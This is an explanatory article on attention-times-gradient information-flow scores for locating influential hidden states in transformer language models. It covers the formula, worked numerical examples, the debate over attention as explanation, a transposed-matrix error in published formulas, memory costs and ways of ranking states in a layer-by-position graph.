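# Using attention and saliency-based information-flow scores to locate influential hidden states in transformer language models

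## What the method looks for and the parts of a transformer it reads

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. In doing so, it produces an intermediate vector, called a hidden state, for each piece of the text at each layer. A mechanism called attention moves information between these vectors, and information-flow scores estimate which of those movements mattered to a particular output. Each score is the strength of an attention link multiplied by a gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes as the link changes. Researchers can use the scores to look for the few hidden states through which much of the relevant information passes.

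The technique belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied it to few-shot prompts, which give a model some solved examples before the one it has to solve. A short few-shot prompt is used here to introduce all the parts: "Review: a warm and funny film. Sentiment: Positive. Review: dull from start to finish. Sentiment: Negative. Review: I loved every minute. Sentiment:". A good model continues with "Positive".

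### From the prompt to an answer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the prompt has 33 tokens, with "Positive" at position 11, "Negative" at position 23 and the last colon at position 33. Real tokenizers split some words into pieces, which changes these numbers but nothing else here. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and its layers then revise these vectors in sequence.

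A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer. GPT-2 XL, the model that Wang and colleagues mainly studied, has 48 layers, so it produces 33 × 48 = 1,584 hidden states for this 33-token prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) draws the computation as a grid of these states, with tokens along one side and layers along the other.

Each layer has two blocks. The first is attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel. Within a head, each position has a query vector, which the head compares with a key vector from every position it may read. The softmax function turns the results into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each reading position. Every source position also has a value vector, a transformed copy of its hidden state, and the head adds up the value vectors in proportion to the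 weights. Suppose that at the last colon a head gives weight 0.6 to "Positive", whose value vector is (2, 0), and 0.4 to "Negative", whose value vector is (0, 1). The weighted sum is (1.2, 0.4). The weights determine how much the head draws from each position, but the information itself is in the value vectors. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) therefore warn against relying on the weights alone, because a large weight on a very short value vector still contributes very little.

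GPT-2 XL is a decoder-only transformer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, call this the predominant design among leading models. Its causal mask lets each position read only itself and earlier positions, so only the last colon can read the whole prompt. "Positive" at position 11, for example, can take information from "warm" and "funny" but not from "dull" or "loved", which come later.

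The attention block does not replace the hidden state with what its heads have gathered. It adds their output to the state that was already there, an arrangement known as the residual connection. The second block, the feed-forward or MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), is a small network that transforms the state at each position and adds its result as well. Leaving aside a rescaling step before each block, the rule for one position in one layer is:

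new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The MLP block processes each position separately. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally, only attention heads read across positions. Attention links are therefore the only places where information can cross from one token to another, which makes attention a sensible thing to score. These links don't show what the MLP blocks do with the information once it arrives.

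After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at position 33 by a matrix to get one number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Loss and gradient

The loss measures how far the model was from the right answer. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If "Positive" gets a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22, and at 0.4 the loss is about 0.92.

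A gradient is a slope. For example, suppose the last colon attends to "Positive" with a weight of 0.30 in one head, and the loss is 0.223. If raising that weight to 0.31 while keeping all the others fixed lowers the loss to 0.219, the slope is −0.004 / 0.01 = −0.4. The minus sign means that more attention to "Positive" makes the right answer more likely. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the slopes for all the weights in a single pass from the loss back through the model, without changing each one separately.

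Multiplying the weight by its slope gives 0.30 × −0.4 = −0.12. Cutting the link should therefore raise the loss by about 0.12, provided the slope stays the same as the weight falls from 0.30 to 0. The slope may change along the way, so this first-order estimate, which uses only the slope at the current weight, is accurate for very small changes but may be wrong for one as large as cutting the link.

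The method estimates the effect of cutting each link because there are too many links to cut and measure one at a time. Under the causal mask, 33 positions have 33 × 34 / 2 = 561 links between reader and source in each layer, counting each position's link to itself. Over 48 layers, that makes 26,928 links, even with all the heads in a layer grouped together. Cutting each one in turn would take 26,928 runs of the model, while computing the gradients for the estimates takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

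Besides being convenient, gradients follow the same paths as information flow. A position outside the answer can affect it only through attention, so the gradient travels back along the same links. *GRAIL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses this to score reasoning tokens. The gradient of the answer's loss at an earlier token is nonzero only where attention has carried information from that token to the answer.

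### Aggregating and broadcasting states

An aggregating state is a hidden state that collects information from many earlier positions. In the example, the state of "Positive" after an early layer could be an aggregating state if the heads there have gathered information from "warm", "funny" and "film" into it. A broadcasting state is one that many later positions, or the answer position, read from. The state of "Positive" after a deeper layer could be a broadcasting state if the last colon reads the link between praise and the label from it. Wang and colleagues found roughly this sequence for label words, which gather information in the early layers and pass it on in the late ones.

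A single hidden state can both aggregate and broadcast information, and a useful one often should, since information that isn't used later cannot affect the answer. But aggregation is measured from the links into a state and broadcasting from the links out of it, so a state can score high on one and low on the other.

Tokens other than label words also gather information. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) mentions two examples from earlier research: Gurnee and Tegmark found that the state at a full stop holds summary information about the sentence before it, and Geva and colleagues found that models concentrate information about a person or place at the last token of its name. This suggests that the full stop after "film" may also be worth examining. According to the theoretical analysis in *InfoFlow* (2026), gathering doesn't require many layers,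 because a single attention head can bring together information from an entire sequence at one position. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) also applies the word "broadcasting" to whole sentences in a model's written reasoning that receive an outsized share of attention from all later sentences.

The method looks for influential hidden states rather than important tokens because each token has many states, and they are not interchangeable. "Positive" at position 11, for example, has 48 hidden states in GPT-2 XL. An attention head can read other positions only at its own layer. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a head may therefore have to compute something that an earlier position also computes, but only at a later layer. If the state at "Positive" first reflects the tone of its review only at layer 10, the last colon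 cannot get the tone from it at layer 8. Finding that the word "Positive" mattered leaves open whether the influence came from an early-layer state representing the word alone or a middle-layer state summarizing the review.

Meng and colleagues measured how much depth matters, using 1,000 factual statements such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added noise to the vectors for the subject of each sentence, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average in GPT-2 XL. Then they restored one original hidden state at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on its own. The strong effects were in the middle layers at that token and in the last layers at the end of the prompt. Ranking whole tokens would have identified the subject's last token but not the layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge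 Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same two sites in newer models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

### What people want such states for

The most direct use of these scores is to explain an answer. If the last colon draws mainly on the two label words and hardly at all on the new review, the answer "Positive" is less trustworthy than it seems. The scores can also help diagnose reasoning errors. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared attention-times-gradient scores for correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. In the early layers of the incorrect solutions, the scores were concentrated around the step the model was currently writing, with little left for the question.

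Influence scores can also guide compression. If a few states hold most of what the answer needs, it may be possible to drop much of the rest. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on chains of written reasoning. They scored each token with products of gradients and hidden states, kept the tokens with high scores, and trained the model on the shortened chains. On a set of school mathematics problems, one seven-billion-parameter model then wrote 21.3% fewer tokens, with a relative loss of accuracy of 2.4%. When they chose tokens using only attention weights, combined across layers, the saving was nearly identical but the loss was 35.1%. Their method scores hidden states rather than attention links, so this doesn't directly test edge scores, but it does illustrate how much the gradient can add.

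Finally, a located state suggests where to intervene, for instance where to change a model's weights to correct a fact, but it is an imperfect guide. Park and Jo found that the layers where editing worked best overlapped with those they had identified by tracing but did not match them exactly, and they chose the layers to edit by trying them directly.

### The procedure in order

1. Choose a target, the single number whose gradient the model will compute. For the example it could be the loss on "Positive", or the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative". The second isolates the choice between the two labels, while the first also reflects whether the model expects a label at all.
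2. Score the edges, an edge being a link from a source position to a reading position in one layer. This takes one run forward, one sweep back, a multiplication for each link and some rule for combining the heads.
3. Build a graph from the scores. Its nodes may be tokens, as in the work of Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, who average attention weights over layers and heads, or hidden states, as in *Harmonic Circuit* (2026), a study of music models with a node for each position at every layer. Neither of these two graphs uses the gradient score for its edges, which shows that the graph and the score are separate choices.
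4. Rank the states by what flows into them, what flows out of them, or both.
5. Test the top of the ranking by intervention, that is, by changing the computation and measuring what happens to the output. One could block "Positive" from reading its review in the first few layers, see whether the answer changes, and then do the same to some unremarkable word for comparison.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using gradients to shortlist candidates from a large set, then checking the shortlist with interventions. A few backward passes can rank all the candidates, while each intervention requires a separate run. A high score alone does not establish that the model's output depended on the state, because later layers may cancel the state's contribution, and the gradient may change as the link is reduced to zero.

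### Where the score comes from

The idea started with images, when Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of a picture by the size of the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. They reasoned that close to any given picture the network behaves almost like a linear formula, whose coefficients show how much each pixel matters. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the idea to attention. They attached an imaginary switch to each head and measured how sensitive the loss was to it, which works out as the head's output times its gradient. By removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could remove up to 20% of the heads of a translation model and 40% of those of the language model BERT without a noticeable loss of performance. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) scored single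 links between tokens, using a different gradient-based score. Wang and colleagues then combined the saliency idea from Simonyan's group with the multiplication from Michel's, and applied them to each entry of the attention matrix. Their formula is still in use. For example, *METER* (2026) uses it to measure flow between segments of a prompt, and *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026) uses it to trace what drives a model's safety rating of a scene. The formula also shares a weakness with the original image method, because maps made from plain gradients are often noisy, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes in its account of the image methods.

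## Scoring a single attention link

Researchers at first treated attention weights as explanations, assuming that a word with a large weight must have mattered to the answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on models for classifying texts, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with a single attention step near the output. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, tau was about 0.37 between attention and gradient, and about 0.30 between attention and deletion. On newsgroup posts about hockey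 and baseball, tau between attention and gradient was only about 0.1.

Jain and Wallace also changed the weights by hand. In one negative review, the model gave the word "waste" a large weight, but they found a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that left the prediction the same. Randomly shuffling that review's weights moved the prediction by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that if two quite different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, it is misleading to present either as the reason for it.

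Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from altered weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights separately for each text, and perhaps no trained model would produce them. A film review in this dataset also has about 179 words, which the model reduces to one number, so many different weightings should be expected to give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to match the original predictions with attention as different as possible. The resulting adversarial weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used both the original and adversarial weights to guide a simpler network that saw each word in isolation.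 On film reviews, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones, so the learned weights did carry information about which words mattered. On two news datasets, fixing all the weights at equal values lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so attention had little to explain there and those datasets gave little evidence for either side.

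In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) examined the remaining correlation problem with a method close to edge scoring. They removed items one by one from the final attention layer of trained text classifiers until the classification changed. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. In one of their recurrent models, removing the most attended sentence left the decision unchanged for at least 84% of the texts in each of four datasets. They also compared three orders of removal: by attention weight, by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to that weight, and by the product of the two. For every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the weight order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. The product order often needed slightly fewer removals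 than the gradient order.

That product is effectively an edge score, although the models tested were not transformers and the test covered only one layer. In models that did not mix information between positions before the attention layer, attention weights did about as well as gradients. Jain and Wallace found something similar: agreement on film reviews rose to about 0.65 in a model that processed each word separately. This suggests that raw weights may be a poor guide in a transformer, where every layer mixes information between positions.

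*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found similar evidence using prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. When the model was most inclined to use the word, attention to it in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the history of the debate and concludes that attention maps are still useful for forming hypotheses, which interventions must then test.

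Gradient-based scores can also be unreliable. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when saliency measures already exist. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) found that these measures often disagree about the same prediction. They also tested whether the noun with the highest score agreed with the predicted verb in number (singular or plural). For a transformer reading news text, plain gradients multiplied by the input passed 55% of the time, hardly better than picking nouns at random. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the input raised this to 84%. They scored input words, not attention links, but an edge score also relies on one plain gradient.

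### What the weight leaves out

A large attention weight on a short value vector contributes little, so *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) accounts for both. Each value vector is passed through the head's output matrix and multiplied by its attention weight, and the length of the result replaces the weight alone as the link's score.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT gives large attention weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. In the new test, the separator's vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but did not have smaller weights.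 A map of BERT's attention weights therefore overstates the separator's contribution and doesn't show that common words contribute less.

A vector's length does not capture its direction, so a long vector can change a hidden state without affecting the answer. Its length is also the same whichever answer one asks about. The gradient supplies the missing information about direction.

### The formula and what it estimates

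Let A(i, j) be the weight with which position i reads position j in one head of one layer, and let L be the target, for instance the loss on "Positive". The signed score of the link in that head is

signed score(i, j) = A(i, j) × ∂L/∂A(i, j)

where the second factor is the slope of L with respect to that one weight. To see what the product estimates, treat L as a function of this weight alone. The other weights and the value vectors in the layer stay fixed, while everything later in the model responds as usual. If the weight is now a, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the loss at zero:

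L(0) ≈ L(a) − a × L′(a)

Rearranging gives a × L′(a) ≈ L(a) − L(0), so the score estimates how much the link currently adds to the loss, and a negative score marks a link that helps the right answer. The expansion omits a² / 2 times the curvature of L at some point between 0 and a. With equal curvature, the error for a weight of 0.6 is 36 times the error for a weight of 0.1, so the estimate is least reliable for the strongest links. It also assumes that the other weights don't rise to compensate when the link is removed.

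The slope has a simple form. Write v(j) for the value vector of source j and o(i) for the head's output at position i, before the output matrix:

o(i) = A(i, 1) v(1) + A(i, 2) v(2) + … + A(i, i) v(i)

Raising A(i, j) by a tiny amount ε moves o(i) by ε v(j). Let g(i) be the gradient of L with respect to o(i), a vector that lists how fast L changes as each entry of the output changes. The loss then changes by ε times the dot product of g(i) and v(j), which is what one gets by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. So

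∂L/∂A(i, j) = g(i) · v(j)

signed score(i, j) = A(i, j) × (g(i) · v(j))

The score already includes the value vector, so multiplying it by the vector's length would count the length twice. For a given reading position, the score's magnitude is at most Kobayashi and colleagues' measure times the length of the gradient at the attention block's output. It reaches that limit only when the transformed value vector is parallel to the gradient, and it is zero when the two are perpendicular, however long the vector is.

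Adding up the signed scores of everything that position i reads gives

sum over j of A(i, j) × (g(i) · v(j)) = g(i) · o(i)

because the weighted value vectors add up to the head's output. The right-hand side is the first-order estimate for removing that whole output. It is also the product behind the head scores of Michel and colleagues, so the edge scores can be seen as dividing a head's importance among the positions it reads.

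### A worked example

Suppose one head at the last colon of the film-review prompt attends to three words: "Sentiment", just before the colon, and the two label words. The target is the loss on "Positive", and its gradient with respect to the head's output is (0.5, −1.0). For simplicity, the output matrix is the identity.

| Source | Weight | Value vector | Weight × length | Gradient · value | Signed score |
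|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sentiment" | 0.6 | (2.2, 1.0) | 1.45 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "Positive" | 0.3 | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.30 | −1.0 | −0.30 |
| "Negative" | 0.1 | (2.0, −1.0) | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

"Sentiment" ranks first by attention weight and by weight times length, but last by the size of the score, because its value vector is almost at right angles to the gradient. "Negative" has a sixth of the weight of "Sentiment" but a score more than three times as large in magnitude. The sign of the score indicates whether cutting a link should raise or lower the loss. Cutting the link from "Positive" should raise it by about 0.30, and cutting the link from "Negative" should lower it by about 0.20.

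The head's output is (1.52, 0.8), and its dot product with the gradient is 0.76 − 0.80 = −0.04, which is also the sum of the three signed scores. The head as a whole seems to have almost no effect on the answer, although two of its links have substantial effects in opposite directions.

### Choices that change the ranking

The formula leaves several decisions open, and papers don't always state which choices they made. One is the target. Wang and colleagues use the task's loss, and *METER* uses cross-entropy, which is the same negative log probability. Using the difference between the two labels' logits instead can change the ranking. Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.4, "Negative" 0.2 and all other tokens 0.4 together, and a link raises both label logits by a small amount ε. The loss falls by 0.4ε because the labels gain probability from the other tokens, but the logit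 difference doesn't change, so the link gets a nonzero score only under the loss. The logit difference is also less affected by how confident the model already is. A link that favours "Positive" has a negative score under the loss and a positive one under the difference.

When the model gets the answer wrong, one also has to choose which label to use for the loss. The loss on the correct label shows which links helped or hurt that answer, while the loss on the label the model produced is the more natural choice for tracing the source of the mistake.

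The next step is to combine the scores from different heads. If a link scores +0.3 in one head and −0.3 in another, taking absolute values and then adding gives 0.6, while adding first and then taking the absolute value gives 0. Since first-order effects add up, the signed sum estimates the effect of cutting the link in all heads at once, so adding first suits an intervention that does this. The sum of absolute values measures how much the heads depend on the link separately, including where their effects cancel. In the current version of their paper, Wang and colleagues add first and report that the other order gives similar results on their tasks, but this may not hold for a prompt with strongly opposed heads. Some papers also divide by the number of heads, which doesn't change the ranking of links within a model.

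Some researchers also turn the scores into shares. *Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) normalises the scores going into each sentence the model wrote. This makes steps with large and small gradients comparable, but it discards the overall size, so a step that barely affects the target can have shares as large as those of a decisive one. Shares also depend on the number of sources. In the early layers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the premise that should start the reasoning scored 0.335 when the prompt held only relevant premises in the right order, 0.205 with the order shuffled and 0.078 with irrelevant premises added. Some of the last drop may simply reflect the total being split among more sentences.

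The five flow values that *METER* gives for each condition add up to 1, so they must be shares as well. On questions about causes stated in the text, the flow from the evidence to the chosen option was 0.169 of the total for correct answers and 0.125 for wrong ones. The lower share for wrong answers does not necessarily mean that the flow itself was smaller.

Anyone who normalises the scores should take absolute values first. In the worked example, the absolute scores give shares of 0.11, 0.54 and 0.36. Dividing the signed scores by their sum of −0.04 would give −1.5, 7.5 and −5, which are useless as shares. A small change in any score would also change these values greatly.

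For a longer output, one can use a single target for the whole text or a separate target for each generated token. With 200 tokens, this means either adding up their losses and running one backward pass, or running 200 backward passes, one per token. Because gradients add, the signed scores from the single pass equal the sum of the 200 separate sets. But if a link lowers the loss on one token and raises it on another, its scores can cancel out, just as they can across heads, and the total no longer shows which tokens the link affected. Separate targets avoid both problems but need much more compute. A compromise is to use one target per sentence or reasoning step.

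### A transposed matrix in print

Anyone who implements the score from the papers should know about an error in a widely copied formula. The first version of the paper by Wang and colleagues printed the score for a layer as

sum over heads of | Aᵀ ∂L/∂A |

where Aᵀ is the attention matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Taken literally, this is a matrix product, which combines the weights for one source with the gradients for another and adds the results over all readers. The authors later corrected it to an element-by-element product.

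A two-token example shows the difference. Each row corresponds to the position that attends, and each column to the position it attends to. In one head, position 1 attends only to itself, while position 2 attends to position 1 with weight 0.7 and to itself with weight 0.3. The gradients are both 0 in the first row, and −0.4 and 0.2 in the second.

| Reader and source | Element by element | Transposed product |
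|---|---|---|
| 1 reads 1 | 0 | −0.28 |
| 1 reads 2 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2 reads 1 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| 2 reads 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The transposed product gives a score of 0.14 to position 1 attending to position 2, a link that the causal mask forbids. It also shrinks the score of the only link that carries information between the tokens from −0.28 to −0.12.

The transpose probably comes from Michel and colleagues' formula for whole heads, which transposes one vector to write its dot product with another. Liu and colleagues repeat the transpose, and *METER* still uses it in 2026. Both papers describe the result as a score for each element of the attention matrix, which only the element-by-element product provides, so the error may be in the printed formula but not in the code.

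Papers also differ on which direction of flow the entry (i, j) represents. Wang and colleagues and *METER* define it as flow from j to i, which fits a matrix whose rows correspond to the tokens doing the attending. Liu and colleagues define it as flow from i to j, which in the usual layout would mean that information moves from later tokens to earlier ones.

### Computing the scores

In pseudocode, the whole calculation is:

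```
switch off dropout
choose an attention routine that stores its weights
make sure gradients flow back from the output to every layer

run the model on the prompt
for each layer l:
    keep A[l]              # heads × readers × sources, after the softmax
    request the gradient at A[l]

target = -log(probability of the answer token)
    # or: logit("Positive") - logit("Negative")
run backpropagation from target

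for each layer l:
    G = gradient at A[l]
    S = A[l] * G           # element by element
    edge[l] = abs(sum of S over heads)
    # or: sum over heads of abs(S)
    save edge[l], then free A[l] and G
```

A[l] must be the same array that the model multiplies by the value vectors. If it is a copy, the gradient is empty. An equivalent method multiplies each attention weight by an extra factor of 1 and takes the gradient with respect to that factor, which gives the signed score directly.

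Three checks catch most mistakes. The signed scores in each row should add up to the dot product of the head's output and its gradient, apart from rounding. When the target is a single next token, every row in the last layer should be zero except the one for the answer position, because no other position can still affect the output. The third check is to raise a single attention weight by 0.001, run the rest of the model again, and compare the change in the target, divided by 0.001, with the gradient.

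The scoring code needs an attention routine that stores its weights, which most current software doesn't do by default. The textbook procedure computes the full matrix of weights for a head, writes it to memory and then multiplies it by the value vectors. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention combine these steps. They work through the matrix in small blocks that fit into the processor's fastest memory, add each block's contribution to the output and discard the block. They keep only the output and one normalising number per row, then recompute and discard the blocks during the backward pass. Neither the full matrix A nor its gradient ever exists in memory, so the scoring code can't read them. In the Hugging Face Transformers library, the usual remedy is to load the model with the "eager" attention option, which follows the textbook procedure.

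Storing the attention weights and their gradients takes memory that grows with the square of the prompt's length. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads in each of its 48 layers, so the 33-token example has 48 × 25 × 33² = 1,306,800 weights. These take about 5 megabytes at four bytes each, and their gradients take the same amount. At the model's maximum length of 1,024 tokens, weights and gradients together need about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a single large graphics processor.

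Longer prompts need far more memory. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a prompt of 8,192 tokens produces 32 × 32 × 8,192² ≈ 68.7 billion attention weights. At two bytes each, they take up 137 gigabytes, or 275 with their gradients, not counting the model itself or its other intermediate results. For a prompt four times as long, the attention weights and gradients would take up sixteen times as much, about 4.4 terabytes.

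Because the gradient is a dot product, one can avoid this by leaving the fused kernel in place and saving only each layer's queries, keys and value vectors, along with the gradient at each head's output. The scoring code can then recompute any attention weight from the queries and keys, and the gradient with respect to that weight from the value vectors and output gradients. For the Llama model at 8,192 tokens, the saved arrays take about 5.4 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The code can rebuild one head's matrix at a time, at 134 megabytes each, and add its scores to a running total for the layer. If only the links into the answer position matter, one row per head is enough, or about 8.4 million scores for the whole model.

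## Building the graph and ranking the states in it

Scoring produces one matrix of edge scores per layer. The graph built from these matrices needs a separate node for each position at each layer, so that it can identify hidden states and not just important words. It also needs a bottom row of nodes for the token vectors that enter layer 1. The score in row i and column j of layer l's matrix becomes an edge from the state of position j after layer l − 1 to the state of position i after layer l. For the 33-token film-review prompt, the GPT-2 XL graph has 33 × 49 = 1,617 nodes and 25,344 edges between different positions. The residual connection also links each state to the next state at the same position. The attention score doesn't measure that link, so methods that follow information through several layers have to assign it a weight separately.

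### Inflow, outflow and group averages

The simplest ranking adds up the edges at each node. Leaving out the links from a position to itself, which carry nothing between tokens:

inflow(i, l) = sum over j < i of edge[l](i, j)

outflow(i, l) = sum over k > i of edge[l+1](k, i)

A state's inflow is a row sum that measures aggregation, and its outflow is a column sum that measures broadcasting. The two sums come from different layers, which is easy to get wrong in code. Suppose that in layer 5, "Positive" reads "warm" with a score of 0.10 and "funny" with 0.08, and that the last colon reads "Positive" with a score of 0.03 in layer 5 and 0.20 in layer 6. The state of "Positive" after layer 5 then has an inflow of 0.18 and an outflow of 0.20. The 0.03 counts toward the outflow of its state after layer 4, because the heads in layer 5 read the output of layer 4.

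Row sums of raw attention weights are nearly useless for ranking states, since every full row adds up to 1. Column sums vary, but under a causal mask they favour early tokens. For example, if each of 33 positions spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions, the first token receives 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/33 ≈ 3.1 from later positions and the 32nd receives 0.03. Edge scores have less of this bias because a link that doesn't affect the target scores about zero, however large its attention weight. It still helps to compare a state with others at similar positions.

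A large inflow may come from one source or from many, and only a state with many sources fits the definition of an aggregating state. Dividing the square of the sum of the incoming link scores by the sum of their squares gives an effective number of sources. This number is 9 for nine links of 0.02, 1 for a single link of 0.18, and about 2 for the two links into "Positive".

Information may also enter a position in one layer and leave it twenty layers later, carried in between by the residual connection. In that case, no single state has both a high inflow and a high outflow. One remedy is to add up a position's inflow over all layers up to l and its outflow over all layers after l. Adding is reasonable because the causal mask prevents information that has left a position from returning, so no route through the model uses two links into the same position or two links out of it.

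One can score a kind of link, rather than a particular state, by averaging the scores between two groups of tokens, as Wang and colleagues do for label words. Sums can mislead here because the groups of links may differ greatly in size. Of the 528 links between different positions in one layer, only two run from a label word to the last colon. If these two score 0.1 each and 494 miscellaneous links score 0.001 each, the miscellaneous links have the larger sum (0.494 against 0.2), but their average is a hundredth of the other. However, one strong link in a large group barely changes that group's average.

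Column sums can also be limited to a chosen set of attending positions. As a baseline for its method, *GraphGhost* (2025) ranks input tokens by the attention they receive from the whole generated answer in the final layer, averaged over heads. This measures outflow to the answer only, but it uses raw weights from a single layer.

A column sum counts attention from every token equally, whether or not anything else depends on that token. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) address this in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* by treating an attention matrix as a random walk, which moves from one token to another with probability equal to the attention weight. A column sum corresponds to a single step from a random starting token. Their score, TokenRank, is the share of time a long walk spends at each token, as in PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. In their five-token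 illustration, most tokens attend to one token, which attends mainly to a second, which attends mainly to a third. The first has the highest column sum, but the third has the highest TokenRank.

Erel and colleagues developed this for image models, in which tokens can attend in both directions. In a decoder-only language model the first token can attend only to itself, so a walker that reaches it never leaves, and a long enough walk assigns all the importance to that token. PageRank's random restarts prevent this. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses them to decide which tokens' stored keys and values matter most:

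π = (1 − α)u + απP

Here π is the vector of importances, P the matrix of transition probabilities, u the distribution from which the walk restarts, and α the probability of continuing without a restart. A walk over one attention matrix passes through the same layer repeatedly, whereas a transformer applies each layer once, so the importances summarize one attention pattern rather than trace what the model computed.

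### Gradient times hidden state

One can also score a state without using its edges. Backpropagation gives a gradient for every hidden state, and the dot product of a state and its gradient is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing that state, just as weight times gradient is for an edge.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used a variant of this at every layer of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with the logit of the predicted token as the target. They multiplied the state and the gradient entry by entry, took the length of the resulting vector instead of its sum, and divided by the total so that the scores at each layer added up to 1. Taking the length removes the sign and keeps positive and negative entries from cancelling. For example, a state of (2, 1) and a gradient of (0.5, −1) have the entry-by-entry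 product (1, −1), whose sum is 0 but whose length is about 1.41. Because the scores are shares of each layer's total, they don't show whether a state matters more at one layer than at another.

In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple", the word "owned" scored high only in the first few layers. The tokens of "Beats Music" stayed relevant until deep in the network, where relevance shifted to the last position. On average, over about 1,200 factual prompts per model, the subject's tokens remained relevant until about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

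Outflow would show a different pattern. If the last position reads the company's name at layer 30, the name's outflow is high for the state that layer 30 reads, but gradient times hidden state can already be high at layer 10, because the residual connection carries the state's contents up to layer 30. This node score therefore shows that something in the state will matter later, while outflow shows when other positions read it.

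A node's score need not equal the sum of its outgoing edge scores, partly because of the difference in timing. The gradient at a state also includes the state's effect on its own MLP blocks and on the queries and keys that determine later attention weights. The edge score measures the effect of scaling each weight up or down and leaves out the effect of the states that produced it.

The rescaling step before each block creates another, less obvious difference between the signed node score and outflow. GPT-2 and most current models bring each state to a standard size before the attention block, so enlarging a state by 1% doesn't change the input to the next attention block. The signed node score measures the effect of exactly this kind of change, so the next layer's attention contributes nothing to it, apart from a negligible effect of the small constant that prevents division by zero in the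 rescaling. Later layers do contribute, because the model has by then added other vectors to the state, and enlarging the original part changes the state's direction. Outflow avoids the problem because the edge score scales the link after the rescaling. A state can therefore have a large outflow in the next layer and a signed node score near zero. The length that Geva and colleagues use is less affected, because its entries can't cancel.

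### Attention rollout and maximum flow

Inflow, outflow and the node score don't show which route information from an early word takes to the answer. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace routes through all the layers using only attention weights.

They first make room for the residual connection by adding the identity matrix I to the layer's attention matrix W, averaged over heads. Halving the result makes the rows sum to 1 again:

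A = 0.5W + 0.5I

This gives the old state and the attention output equal importance in every layer, even though one may be much longer than the other.

Attention rollout treats each corrected weight as the proportion of information that passes along a link. It multiplies the weights along a route to get the route's strength, then adds the strengths of all routes from an input token to a later state to get the token's influence on that state. Multiplying the layers' matrices, with the latest layer on the left, computes this influence for all pairs at once.

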